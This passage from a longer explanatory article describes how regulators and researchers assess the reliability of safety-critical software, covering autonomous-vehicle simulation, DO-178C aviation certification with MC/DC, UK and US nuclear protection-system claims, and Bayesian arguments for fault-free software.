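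The simulator also gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so the test could not reveal crashes caused by failing to detect an object. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the difficulty of imitating human drivers over long periods. Autoware's real crash rate could be higher than the estimate, or perhaps lower if real drivers are more forgiving than simulated ones.

Running the simulator for longer cannot fix such errors. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between a simulated estimate and a road estimate into three parts:

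(simulated estimate − simulator's true rate) + (simulator's true rate − real rate) + (real rate − road estimate).

More simulation reduces the first part, and more driving reduces the third. The second part, the simulator's bias, stays the same until someone improves the simulator.

In an example with invented numbers, a car has 17 near misses in 500 situations on the road, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated situations, a rate of 2.25%. The testers want to be 95% sure that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results make them only 83% sure. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%, and only a better simulator takes it past 95%. The testers then run 50,000 simulations and estimate a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. This narrow interval applies only to the simulator, and it excludes the 3.4% rate seen on the road.

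A margin of two percentage points is useless when the crash rate is a few per million miles. To check a simulator's crash rate to within 30%, testers need about 43 real crashes. That takes 14 million miles at the human crash rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. The same check for deaths, which occur at 1.09 per 100 million miles, takes 3.9 billion miles. That much driving would be enough to estimate the rate without the simulator. With less driving, testers will probably see no failures, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a simulator that wrongly produces none would then appear to match reality.

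Developers can argue that checking the simulator's parts is enough, which is much easier than checking it against crashes. In the earlier example, measuring the rate of hard braking to within 20% takes about a million trips, while measuring the crash rate that precisely takes about 96 million. Developers can then use a test track to find out how the car responds to hard braking. This seems to me the best argument for simulation, but it applies only to crash causes that someone has included in the simulator.

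The road records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers logs that record when a car's safety monitor made a mistake, but not whether the mistake was a missed danger or a false alarm. It shows that an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can still draw dangerously optimistic conclusions.

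### Scenario-based testing and when to stop

Importance sampling needs an estimate of how likely each simulated run is in reality. Much of the industry's testing doesn't use one. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose situations they expect to be difficult, such as a car cutting in, and vary details like speed and distance. Zhao and colleagues argue that engineers who test this way still don't know when to stop or how much risk remains.

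ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design is inadequate, uses the failure-free formula to set the distance after which ordinary test driving can stop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that the result counts only if the test route covers the relevant situations well enough.

Scenario testers often stop when they reach a coverage target instead, such as trying every combination of speed and distance on a grid. The target depends on how finely they draw the grid, and reaching it does not give a failure probability. For that they would need

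θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ,

where θᵢ is the probability of failure in scenario type i and wᵢ is that type's share of real driving. If a car fails 1% of the time in one type of scenario, this adds 10⁻⁶ to θ when the type makes up one in 10,000 real situations, but 2 × 10⁻³ when it makes up a fifth of them. The test results look the same in both cases.

Scenario testing is not always better at finding faults either. Suppose testers can run 10,000 tests and divide them equally among 100 types of scenario, only one of which can trigger the fault that causes those 1% failures. They could instead pick situations at random, in proportion to how often they occur in real driving.

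| Share of real driving with the fault | Chance of finding it with 100 tests of each type | Chance of finding it with 10,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| One in 5 | 63% | Almost 100% |

Scenario testing is much better at finding the rare fault, but random testing is better at finding the fault that would cause 2,000 times as many failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better, which suggests that developers should use both.

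The Michigan researchers, Liu and colleagues, offer a stopping rule for their 14 skill tests. They assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and they keep adding cases until the passed ones cover enough of the possibilities for 95% confidence. In their worked example, they assume zero chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case. Their own results give a reason to doubt this, because the roundabout fault appeared only when the two vehicles were in one particular, subtle position relative to each other. Autoware could therefore have passed one case and still got stuck in a very similar one.

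## What aviation regulators accept instead of statistical proof

No test or shortcut described so far could show that an airliner's software fails less than once in a billion hours, and aviation regulators do not ask for such proof. Instead, they ask the manufacturer to calculate how often the hardware will fail and to show that the software's developers followed a demanding process for preventing and finding mistakes. One example is the thrust reversers on a hypothetical twin-engine airliner, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards after landing to help the aircraft stop. If one opened in flight, the pilots could lose control.

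### Classing the hazards

The manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function could go wrong and how bad the result would be. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that a function that does the wrong thing, or acts when it shouldn't, is often more dangerous than one that stops working. For example, engineers might class a thrust reverser failing to open after landing as major, because the wheel brakes still work, and one opening in flight as catastrophic. Regulators would then allow the first to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours and the second about once in a billion.

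The rule behind these limits is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness standards for large aircraft. It requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" but gives no number for that phrase. The hourly limits are in the FAA's current guidance, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, which replaced a version from 1988. The agency issued it three days after its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the rule in August 2024.

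Besides setting a numerical limit, the rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, and the FAA treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. The agency also will not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure condition can occur. However, the guidance allows a result up to three times the limit to count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

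### Calculating the hardware failures

Suppose a reverser can open in flight only if its lock has broken and a valve then fails. The lock can break without anyone noticing. It does so about once in a million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is already broken on a given flight is at most about

10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 10⁻³.

If the valve also fails once in a million hours, the reverser opens in flight about 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ times an hour, which meets the limit. If the mechanics checked the lock only every 10,000 hours, the valve would have to be ten times more reliable. Before relying on inspections, manufacturers must show the FAA that they cannot reasonably improve the design by adding a sensor to detect the broken lock or a further barrier to back it up.

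Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. The same condition applied to the programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment. Engineers therefore look for anything that could disable both the lock and the valve, such as a fluid leak, a local fire or the same maintenance error. They can't be certain of finding every common cause, but they can check how far apart the parts are, and they have failure records for similar valves.

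They have no such figure for the software that tells the valve when to open.

### Assurance levels for software

For simple systems, the FAA still accepts exhaustive testing for finding design mistakes. For complex ones it accepts "development assurance", because engineers may be unable to identify all of a system's possible states, let alone test them. The main standard for software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes it as an update, not a substantial revision, of the 1992 edition, DO-178B. Its main additions are separate supplements on newer techniques such as formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software.

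DO-178C gives no guidance on software reliability models. Its stated reason, quoted by Daniels and Tudor, is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The standard also states that developing software to a particular level does not give it a failure rate, so engineers may not enter one in the hardware calculation.

Instead, the software gets a design assurance level based on the worst failure condition it could cause. According to LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing*, engineers assign the levels under ARP4754B, an industry guide to developing aircraft systems, then pass them to the software team. The objectives in the table are from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

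| Level | Worst failure condition | Limit for that condition, per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 |

The reverser software could cause a catastrophe, so it has to meet all 71 objectives of level A. The developers can mostly choose how to meet them. The 10⁻⁹ that Rapita Systems lists as the "failure rate" for level A is the limit for the failure condition, and nobody has measured the software against it.

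### Traceability and independence

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the reversers, the chain could look like this:

- **System requirement:** a reverser must not open in flight.
- **Software requirement:** open the reversers only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse thrust.
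- **Detailed requirement:** treat the aircraft as on the ground if the landing-gear struts are compressed or the wheels are spinning.
- **Code:** a decision that combines the three signals.
- **Tests:** combinations of the signals, with the expected result for each.

A reviewer can follow the links downwards to find requirements that nobody implemented, or upwards to find code that no requirement calls for, such as a leftover maintenance command that opens the reversers. Programmers also add their own requirements. For example, they might ignore any strut signal shorter than a tenth of a second, in case it is electrical noise. This would delay the reversers slightly, so the safety engineers would have to consider its effect on the whole aircraft.

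For some objectives, the standard requires independence, meaning that someone outside the development team does the checking. The checker will catch many slips, but may misunderstand the problem in the same way the developers did. Several of Knight and Leveson's programmers shared misunderstandings with one another.

The FAA cannot check all this work itself. Rushby wrote in 2011 that much of the checking fell to engineers approved by the agency but employed by the manufacturers. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but these engineers know the product better than outsiders would, and there are more of them. Rushby was more worried about manufacturers outsourcing software to companies with no tradition of safety work and then supervising them less closely.

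### Modified condition/decision coverage

The best-known objective is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which applies only to level A and measures how thoroughly tests have exercised a program's logic. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that regulators rely on coverage partly because nobody has found an objective way to measure software quality by testing.

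The reverser software contains the decision

(A or B) and C,

where A means that the struts are compressed, B that the wheels are spinning, and C that the pilot has selected reverse. Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* uses the same expression to show how little some weaker criteria require. Two tests, one with all three inputs true and one with all three false, make every input and the final result both true and false at least once.

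If a programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the code would read (A or B) or C, and a reverser would open in flight whenever the pilot selected reverse. Both tests would still pass, because neither includes an airborne aircraft with reverse selected.

MC/DC also requires the tests to show that each input can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Struts compressed (A) | Wheels spinning (B) | Reverse selected (C) | Should the reverser open? |
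|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the struts, tests 2 and 3 only in the wheels, and tests 1 and 4 only in the pilot's selection. The result changes in each pair. The code with the mistyped "or" fails test 3, because the reverser opens when it should stay shut. Code with "and" between A and B would fail test 1, and code without C would fail test 4.

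Testing every combination of three inputs would take eight tests, so MC/DC saves only a few here. With ten inputs, testing every combination would take 1,024 tests, but MC/DC can take as few as 11.

Developers must derive the tests from the requirements, and only then measure which parts of the code the tests have covered. Rushby notes that, besides making testing thorough, this forces developers to write requirements about as detailed as the code, since otherwise the tests would miss some branches, and that any code the tests cannot reach may be unnecessary. A neural network has few branches to cover, which is one reason aviation regulators are developing separate guidance for machine learning.

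Full coverage does not directly measure the failure rate. If the four tests had been random landings from real service, four successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability was below 0.53. The actual tests are much better than random landings at finding a mistyped operator, but nobody knows how to convert that advantage into failures per hour.

### The service record

The main defence of this approach is that it seems to work. Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022 that no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly. Their claim covers nearly thirty years, and 27,012 commercial jets were in service by the end of that period.

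If each of those jets flies roughly nine hours a day, the fleet accumulates about 89 million hours a year. Ten years at that rate without such a loss would give a 95% upper bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This bound covers all the software on an average aircraft together, so it should be compared with the total of 10⁻⁷ for a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. It is about thirty times lower. Some of the jets carry software that predates DO-178B, but counting only half the hours would still leave a wide margin.

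The average could still hide a bad aircraft type. Suppose one type makes up 2% of the fleet and has a coding error that destroys an aircraft once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit for a single failure condition. The type would fly 18 million hours in ten years and have a one-in-six chance of doing so without a crash from the error. The record is therefore good evidence about the industry's software as a whole but much weaker evidence about the next aircraft.

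It also counts only lost aircraft. Rushby lists several software incidents, including one that caused serious injuries, and finds it hard to see how some of the worst flaws passed certification. The programs involved had flown far fewer than a billion hours. From this, Rushby estimates that recent aircraft software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Backup systems and pilots presumably kept some of these failures from causing crashes.

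Even if the software is as good as the record suggests, DO-178C may not be the only reason. Rushby points to other possible reasons, including thorough accident investigations, experienced manufacturers, slow changes in aircraft design, and extensive system and flight testing that does not count under the standard. All airliner software of this kind goes through much the same process, so there is no comparison group to separate these effects.

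A second defence is that regulators have nothing better. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people cite their work to argue that the standard was right not to ask for statistical proof of 10⁻⁹, since nobody can provide it. The arithmetic in the earlier sections supports that premise. But the lack of a better method doesn't show that this one achieves 10⁻⁹, so regulators still have to decide how much unproven risk to accept.

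### The missing link from process to failure rate

The permitted rate of the failure condition falls a hundredfold between level B and level A in the table of assurance levels, but the number of objectives rises only from 69 to 71. Level A also requires more independent checking, but nobody has shown that these additions make software even twice as reliable, let alone a hundred times. In slides titled *Scientific Certification*, Rushby writes that standards of this kind have "no causal or evidential link from processes to goals".

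Littlewood and Strigini argue that under DO-178B, regulators require a very low failure probability, cannot confirm that a system has achieved it, and so certify the system by some other, insufficient method. They accept that good practice is a reasonable way to build software, but object that the industry has collected little hard evidence of how well the practices work. For example, nobody records how often a property that engineers have "proved" about a program later turns out to be false.

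Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, similarly criticizes MC/DC as extremely costly, with unsubstantiated benefits. Jackson proposes that developers state the critical properties of their system, such as that a patient never receives an excessive dose of radiation, and argue, with evidence, that the system has them. An outside expert should be able to check the argument without redoing the work. This would let developers concentrate on the properties whose failure would be most dangerous instead of applying the same techniques everywhere.

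DO-178C rests on an implicit argument of this kind, which Holloway and Graydon, two NASA researchers, reconstructed for the FAA. They found that the argument depends on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements. They also had difficulty identifying the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusions. One possible connection is that following DO-178C makes software more likely to have no dangerous faults, which would lower the expected failure rate without anyone measuring it.

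The bespoke argument that Jackson proposes can be wrong in ways that a well-used standard is not. Rushby cites an independent review that found the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006, to be worthless. Airliners change slowly and resemble each other, so for them, keeping the standard and adding the missing argument seems safer than replacing the standard.

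Companies could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing how many faults they find in level A, B and C software after certification, but according to Rushby, they keep such data to themselves. Experiments can also help. In one that Daniels and Tudor describe, researchers planted 48 errors in the designs of six automotive functions, and human reviewers and two software tools each found all 48. A tool from Tudor's company, based on formal methods, also found an unplanted 49th and was much faster, in one case taking 10 hours instead of 52. The results are useful for choosing a tool, but they don't give a failure rate, and people may find planted errors easier to spot than natural ones.

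Regulators have also disagreed about how far to trust the process. According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA said in a 2014 draft, which it never formally issued, that it would not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a common fault that disabled all the flight controls. The FAA took a different view, and in 2022 the two agencies were still trying to agree on the use of dissimilar software, as in N-version programming. Daniels and Tudor think the research that EASA relied on does not support its position. But Knight and Leveson's counts imply that voting would have cut failures, which is a reasonable basis for wanting a second defence when no one has measured how well the first works.

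### Correct code, wrong requirements

Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from mistaken requirements and none from programming errors. This reflects well on DO-178B, but it also shows that checking code against requirements does not catch mistakes in the requirements themselves.

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, although its software had followed its requirements. According to Daniels and Tudor, one contributing factor was a requirement that delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing-gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. In Jackson's simplified account, the software waited for the wheels to turn while the aircraft was sliding on a film of water.

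The reversers on the invented airliner could fail in the same way. After a gentle landing on a flooded runway, the struts might not be compressed and the wheels might not be spinning, so the software would keep the reversers shut. Test 3 would not reveal the problem, because it checks that the reversers stay shut in those conditions. The mistake is treating strut compression and wheel spin as a reliable sign of whether the aircraft is on the ground.

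The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. A function called MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. Daniels and Tudor note that the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements led it to apply full nose-down trim after the sensor failed.

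The hazard assessment was also flawed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it. Boeing had checked this assumption in a simulator by making the tail surface move, but it had not simulated the failed sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that the sensor set off in the accidents.

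Because Boeing classed the failure condition as major, its allowed probability was 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures did not apply. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rule would have forbidden a design in which one failed sensor could cause it. Better code could not have made up for this design. Even a program mathematically proven to meet its requirements would have pushed the nose down in response to the faulty sensor's readings.

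The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can assume that the crew will respond correctly, which amounts to giving crew failure a probability of zero in the hardware calculation.

Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should test this assumption more carefully. They should work with pilots and human-factors specialists to verify that crews will notice the warning and can act in time, and to consider what happens if crews respond badly or not at all. The guidance also emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times, as Congress instructed in a 2020 law. The changes are sensible, but a manufacturer can still misjudge how a frightened crew will behave.

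Rushby suggests another safeguard, a simple monitor that checks the aircraft-level safety requirement while the main software runs. If the software violates it, the monitor raises an alarm and other systems ignore the software's commands. A monitor for the reversers could block any command to open them while the aircraft was above a certain height. It would need its own source of height data, because if it relied on the same struts and wheels, it could make the same error as the software.

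## What nuclear regulators accept, and where they do use statistical tests

Nuclear regulators, like aviation regulators, rely heavily on evidence about how developers built and checked the software. But British nuclear regulators also let a company claim a failure probability for the software, limit how low that probability can be, and recommend statistical tests to support the claim. Such tests are practical for reactor protection systems because engineers can simulate demands much faster than real ones occur.

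### Testing a protection system

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also asks for about 46,000 failure-free demands to show a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁴ per demand with 99% confidence. At a minute per demand, that takes 32 days on one test rig.

The French companies EDF and AREVA planned a test of this kind for the UK EPR, the reactor design they proposed for Britain. Their *I&C tools, development process and substantiation* (2012) describes a plan to run 50,000 tests on the final version of the protection software. That is slightly more than the formula requires, but a single failure would be too many. Allowing one failure at the same confidence level would take about 66,000 tests.

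Each test is a simulated accident. Engineers work out how the sensor readings would change after, say, a pipe break, feed those readings into the equipment, and check that it responds correctly. ONR wants the accidents to follow the operational profile and every test to start from the same state. Much of the work is specifying the mix of accidents and building the test harness, which supplies the simulated signals. ONR also warns that it can be hard to create an oracle, which judges whether each result is correct.

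Choosing accidents in proportion to their frequency leaves the rare ones almost untested. If large pipe breaks make up one in 10,000 demands, a run of 50,000 tests will include about five of them. If the system succeeds on all five, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 45% of large breaks. The overall figure of 10⁻⁴ is still correct, but a failure during a large break could do far more harm than one on a routine demand. Engineers could test each kind of accident separately, but each would need 46,000 tests. If they don't, they have to rely on design analysis for the rare accidents.

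The confidence level also depends on how the number will be used. ONR expects 95% to 99% confidence in a safety case, but accepts 50% in a probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how often a plant would have different kinds of accidents. At 50% confidence, a claim of 10⁻⁴ takes only about 7,000 tests. A system that had passed all 46,000 tests could be assigned a failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in the risk analysis and 10⁻⁴ in the safety case, based on the same results. The lower number is a reasonable best estimate, but treating it as a demonstrated limit would be badly misleading.

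### Production excellence and independent checks

Even for protection systems, ONR wants the case for the software to rest mainly on its design and development, with statistical tests in support. Companies must show "production excellence", meaning that the developers followed suitable standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. They must also arrange "independent confidence-building", in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished software, preferably using different methods from the supplier's. Statistical testing usually counts as one of these independent checks, because manufacturers rarely do it themselves.

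For the most important systems, ONR expects someone to translate the machine code back into a form that reviewers can compare with the specification, to check for unwanted code. Reviewers also analyse the source code without running it, which is called static analysis.

The independent checks also show how well the developers worked. If the checkers find a significant number of faults, ONR requires the company not only to correct them but also to re-examine its development process, look for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. This is sensible because checkers who find many faults have probably missed others.

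EDF and AREVA listed fourteen independent checks for the UK EPR's protection system, including static analysis, compiler validation, and a review of whether the system software's tests achieved full MC/DC, the coverage measure used in aviation. A "sentencing board" would decide what to do about each finding. The companies excluded the system's operator terminal from the statistical testing because people use it continuously, so it has no separate demands to simulate.

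Of the fourteen checks, only the statistical test gives a failure probability directly. ONR leaves its inspectors to judge how much the others add, so its approach, like DO-178C, does not link process to failure rate.

### Limits on the claim

ONR's starting assumption about software is pessimistic. Without a robust justification, a company can claim only that a computer-based system fails on no more than about three demands in ten. For better claims, the limit depends on the system's safety class, with class 1 the most important:

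| Class | Claim ONR initially expects | Lowest claim with enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

These are failure probabilities per demand, but ONR uses the same numbers as dangerous failures per year for systems that work continuously. The evidence for a yearly claim can't be as strong, because testers can simulate 46,000 demands in weeks but would need 46,000 failure-free years to show 10⁻⁴ per year. ONR accepts that statistical testing applies only to systems that work on demand, so a claim of 10⁻⁴ per year has to rest on the other evidence.

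The limit of 10⁻⁴ is a judgement about current techniques, and ONR would consider a lower claim if those techniques improved. Ten rigs could run 460,000 tests in 32 days, enough to support a claim of 10⁻⁵. The main obstacle is that even a small gap in the operational profile could add more than 10⁻⁵ to the probability of failure.

Littlewood and Strigini think it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system. They point out that a nuclear protection system can in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control relies on huge networks of interacting programs. ONR's limit covers only nuclear systems, but it is the same for a tiny program and a very large one. It is still a useful default, because it stops a company from claiming whatever number its risk calculation needs.

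ONR also limits the claim for all minor control systems together to about 10⁻¹ in any one accident sequence. Otherwise, the claims for four such systems at 10⁻¹ each could be multiplied to give 10⁻⁴, even though none of the systems had gone through the full assessment.

In a British nuclear safety case, each computer-based protection system is assumed to fail at least once in 10,000 demands. If the plant needs better protection than that, the designers have to add another system. Aviation regulators have no equivalent limit, because the aviation calculation of failure probability leaves software out, which amounts to assuming that it never fails.

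### Sizewell B

Sizewell B has two protection systems. According to Littlewood, the primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired secondary system backs it up. The 10⁻⁷ that Littlewood and Strigini cite is the requirement for both together. ONR breaks it down as 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

The simpler system therefore carried the stricter claim.

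Littlewood reports that the original requirement for the primary system was 10⁻⁴, but during the assessment the experts agreed that the evidence supported only 10⁻³. A re-examination of the safety case for the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ was good enough. A later assessment by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated British reactors before ONR, gives the claim for the primary system alone as 10⁻⁴, which may be the original requirement.

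The experts had to reach their figure without statistically representative tests, which were run only after licensing. The developers had tested the software intensively, but their tests did not represent real demands, so nobody could calculate a failure probability from them. The experts also had evidence about the development process and a static analysis that was the largest of its kind ever attempted, although it could not handle some of the more complex code. They had to weigh all this informally. The later tests support their figure, since even 5,000 failure-free demands, the lower of the two reported totals, are enough for 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is no higher than 10⁻³.

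### The UK EPR

The first British safety report for the EPR relied on two computer-based systems, with a combined claim of 10⁻⁹. This is the figure that Littlewood and Strigini found discouraging, but here it covered both systems together, not one piece of software. The claims for the separate systems were also very strong, at 10⁻⁵ for the main protection system, which used the Teleperm XS computer platform, and 10⁻⁴ for a second system on the SPPA-T2000 platform.

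In 2009 the *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* by the regulator, HSE, called the claims "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". The first was beyond the usual limit for computer-based systems. The second was at the limit, even though, as far as HSE knew, the developers of SPPA-T2000 had not followed the nuclear standards for protection systems. The same company had originally developed both platforms. HSE was also concerned that faults in less important systems could interfere with the protection system, because those systems could send it commands.

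EDF and AREVA had examined whether weaker reliability claims would be enough for the plant. They found that more credible figures would probably raise the estimated risk close to or above HSE's basic safety levels. The claims seem to have reflected the plant's requirements more than evidence about the software.

HSE suggested adding a hardware backup like the one at Olkiluoto 3, an EPR in Finland. The companies agreed, and they also reduced their claims for both computer-based systems. The revised claims appear in EDF and AREVA's *General architecture of the Instrumentation and Control systems* (2012):

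| System | Technology | Original claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system | Teleperm XS computers | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Safety automation system | SPPA-T2000 computers | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-computerised safety system | Magnetic and transistor logic | – | 10⁻³ |
| All systems multiplied together | | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

By adding a third system, the companies could claim a failure probability ten times higher for one computer-based system and a hundred times higher for the other, while keeping the same combined probability. This is an improvement because 50,000 tests can support the new claim for the main system.

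The product does not apply to every accident, though, because the non-computerised system has a limited set of automatic functions, such as shutting down the reactor and starting the emergency water supply to the steam generators. Even when all three systems can act, 10⁻⁹ is right only if they fail independently.

### Why the claims may not multiply

At Sizewell B, multiplying the two claims assumes that the secondary system still has only a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing on the demands that defeat the primary. If the two systems have something in common that makes the secondary fail on 1% of those demands, the combined failure probability is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the required 10⁻⁷. Testing the pair together to show 10⁻⁷ with 99% confidence would take 46 million demands, or 88 years at one minute per demand.

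After experiments like Knight and Leveson's, few people would assume that two programs fail independently. ONR says there is still no settled way to demonstrate that two complex computer-based systems are independent. Where a plant needs better than 10⁻⁴ and a failure could release a lot of radioactive material, ONR therefore expects the secondary system to be simple hardware. It may accept two different computer-based systems as a special case, if the company provides an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail.

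Simple hardware contains no software, so it can't share a software fault with a computer, and engineers understand how its parts fail. But a hardware system and a computer system may still depend on the same sensors. For frequent faults on the UK EPR, the main protection system has its own sensors, while the safety automation system and the non-computerised system share a second group. Multiplying the failure probabilities claimed for these two systems gives 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵. If the shared sensors had a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing together, both systems would fail on about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, and the probability of all three systems failing would rise from 10⁻⁹ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

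Commands from different systems also pass through the same types of module on their way to the pumps and valves. These modules are simple, but EDF and AREVA set a common-cause limit of 10⁻⁵ on what they could claim for a single type. To claim a lower figure, they planned to install two types, usually one in the first two of the plant's four separate divisions and the other in the remaining two.

The protection system could also fail from the same cause as the control system that moves the EPR's control rods in normal operation, because both run on Teleperm XS. The control system is supposed to keep the reactor away from conditions that require an emergency shutdown. If a fault in the platform disabled both systems, the reactor could need a shutdown and not get one. The safety automation system, which runs on the other platform, would then have to shut the reactor down. ONR later welcomed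 a change that gave this system an extra shutdown signal, based on high coolant pressure, for accidents in which both the normal water supply to the steam generators and the main protection system fail.

Systems that start out different can become more alike as their suppliers update them. EDF and AREVA planned to reject any change to Teleperm XS or the hardware platform if the change would make the three platforms less diverse. For SPPA-T2000, which Siemens was responsible for, they planned only to monitor changes and react to them.

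Newer designs follow the same pattern. Rolls-Royce SMR, which is developing a small reactor in Britain, plans a main protection system and a separate "diverse protection system".

### The American approach

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids most of these numbers by assuming that the software fails. Its 1993 policy requires an applicant to assess the plant's defence in depth (its successive layers of protection) and the diversity of its control systems. The applicant must consider each possible common-cause failure together with each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If a shared software fault could disable a safety function, the applicant normally has to provide a different way to perform that function, or another function that keeps the plant safe.

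This approach does not require anyone to know how often the software fails, so it needs no statistical test. If the analysis is right, the plant can cope even with software that fails every time. But the applicant may have to install a backup for an accident so rare that the backup makes almost no difference to the overall risk. The approach also gives no estimate of how often the plant will have to depend on its backups.

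The NRC's staff proposed in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) that applicants could use estimates of risk to decide how much defence in depth a plant needs. In some cases a plant might not need any diverse automatic backup. NRC's *Proposed Expanded Policy for Digital I&C CCFs* keeps the existing approach and adds the new one as an alternative. The Commission approved the expansion in NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023).

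An applicant can use the new option without estimating a failure probability for the software. Suppose the plant needs a safety function only in an accident expected once in ten million years. Even if the software failed every time, an accident without that protection would happen only once in ten million years, so a second automatic system would add very little. This argument does not work for an event that happens every year. The applicant must then either provide the second system or show that the software rarely fails, which requires the 46,000 tests.

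## Combining design evidence with operating experience

Neither aviation nor nuclear regulators have a rule for turning evidence about a program's design and development into a failure probability. Bayesian methods offer one, in which an assessor bases a prior on the design evidence and then updates it with results from tests or service. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but it is harder to decide what the design evidence shows and how strong it is.

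### The probability of perfection

If code reviews, static analysis and mathematical proof find no faults, that suggests the software has none, but it gives little idea of how often a missed fault would cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat good practice as evidence of perfection, meaning that the software has no fault that could ever cause the failure in question, rather than as evidence for any particular failure rate above zero.

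An engineer can reasonably argue that a program is so simple, and so thoroughly verified, that it may have no faults. Arguing that a program is so complex that it certainly has faults, but that they will cause a failure less than once in a billion hours, is much harder. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect real experts to be more comfortable with the first argument.

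Perfection is especially valuable for systems with long lives. Let P be the probability that an aircraft's software is perfect, and let q be its chance of failing on each flight if it is not. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the probability of completing n flights without a failure as

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. If P is 0.99, the fleet has at least a 99% chance of never having the failure, however long it flies. If we relied on a failure rate instead, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour to have the same chance over a total of 100 million hours.

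Rushby and colleagues argue that aviation certification already works this way. They say the extra objectives at level A make assessors more confident that the software has no dangerous faults at all, rather than lowering its failure rate by a fixed amount. This is a more plausible reading of the standard, but it still needs a value for P. To estimate it, they suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of mistake those objectives target, or counting how many have failed in service. The estimate would also have to cover mistakes in the system requirements. The 737 MAX's MCAS software correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe, so it would count as perfect if only implementation mistakes were considered.

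Testing every possible input can show directly that a very small program is perfect. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test rig that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, and 32 cores could run them all in under four hours. The result is conclusive if the test oracle is correct and the program stores nothing between runs.

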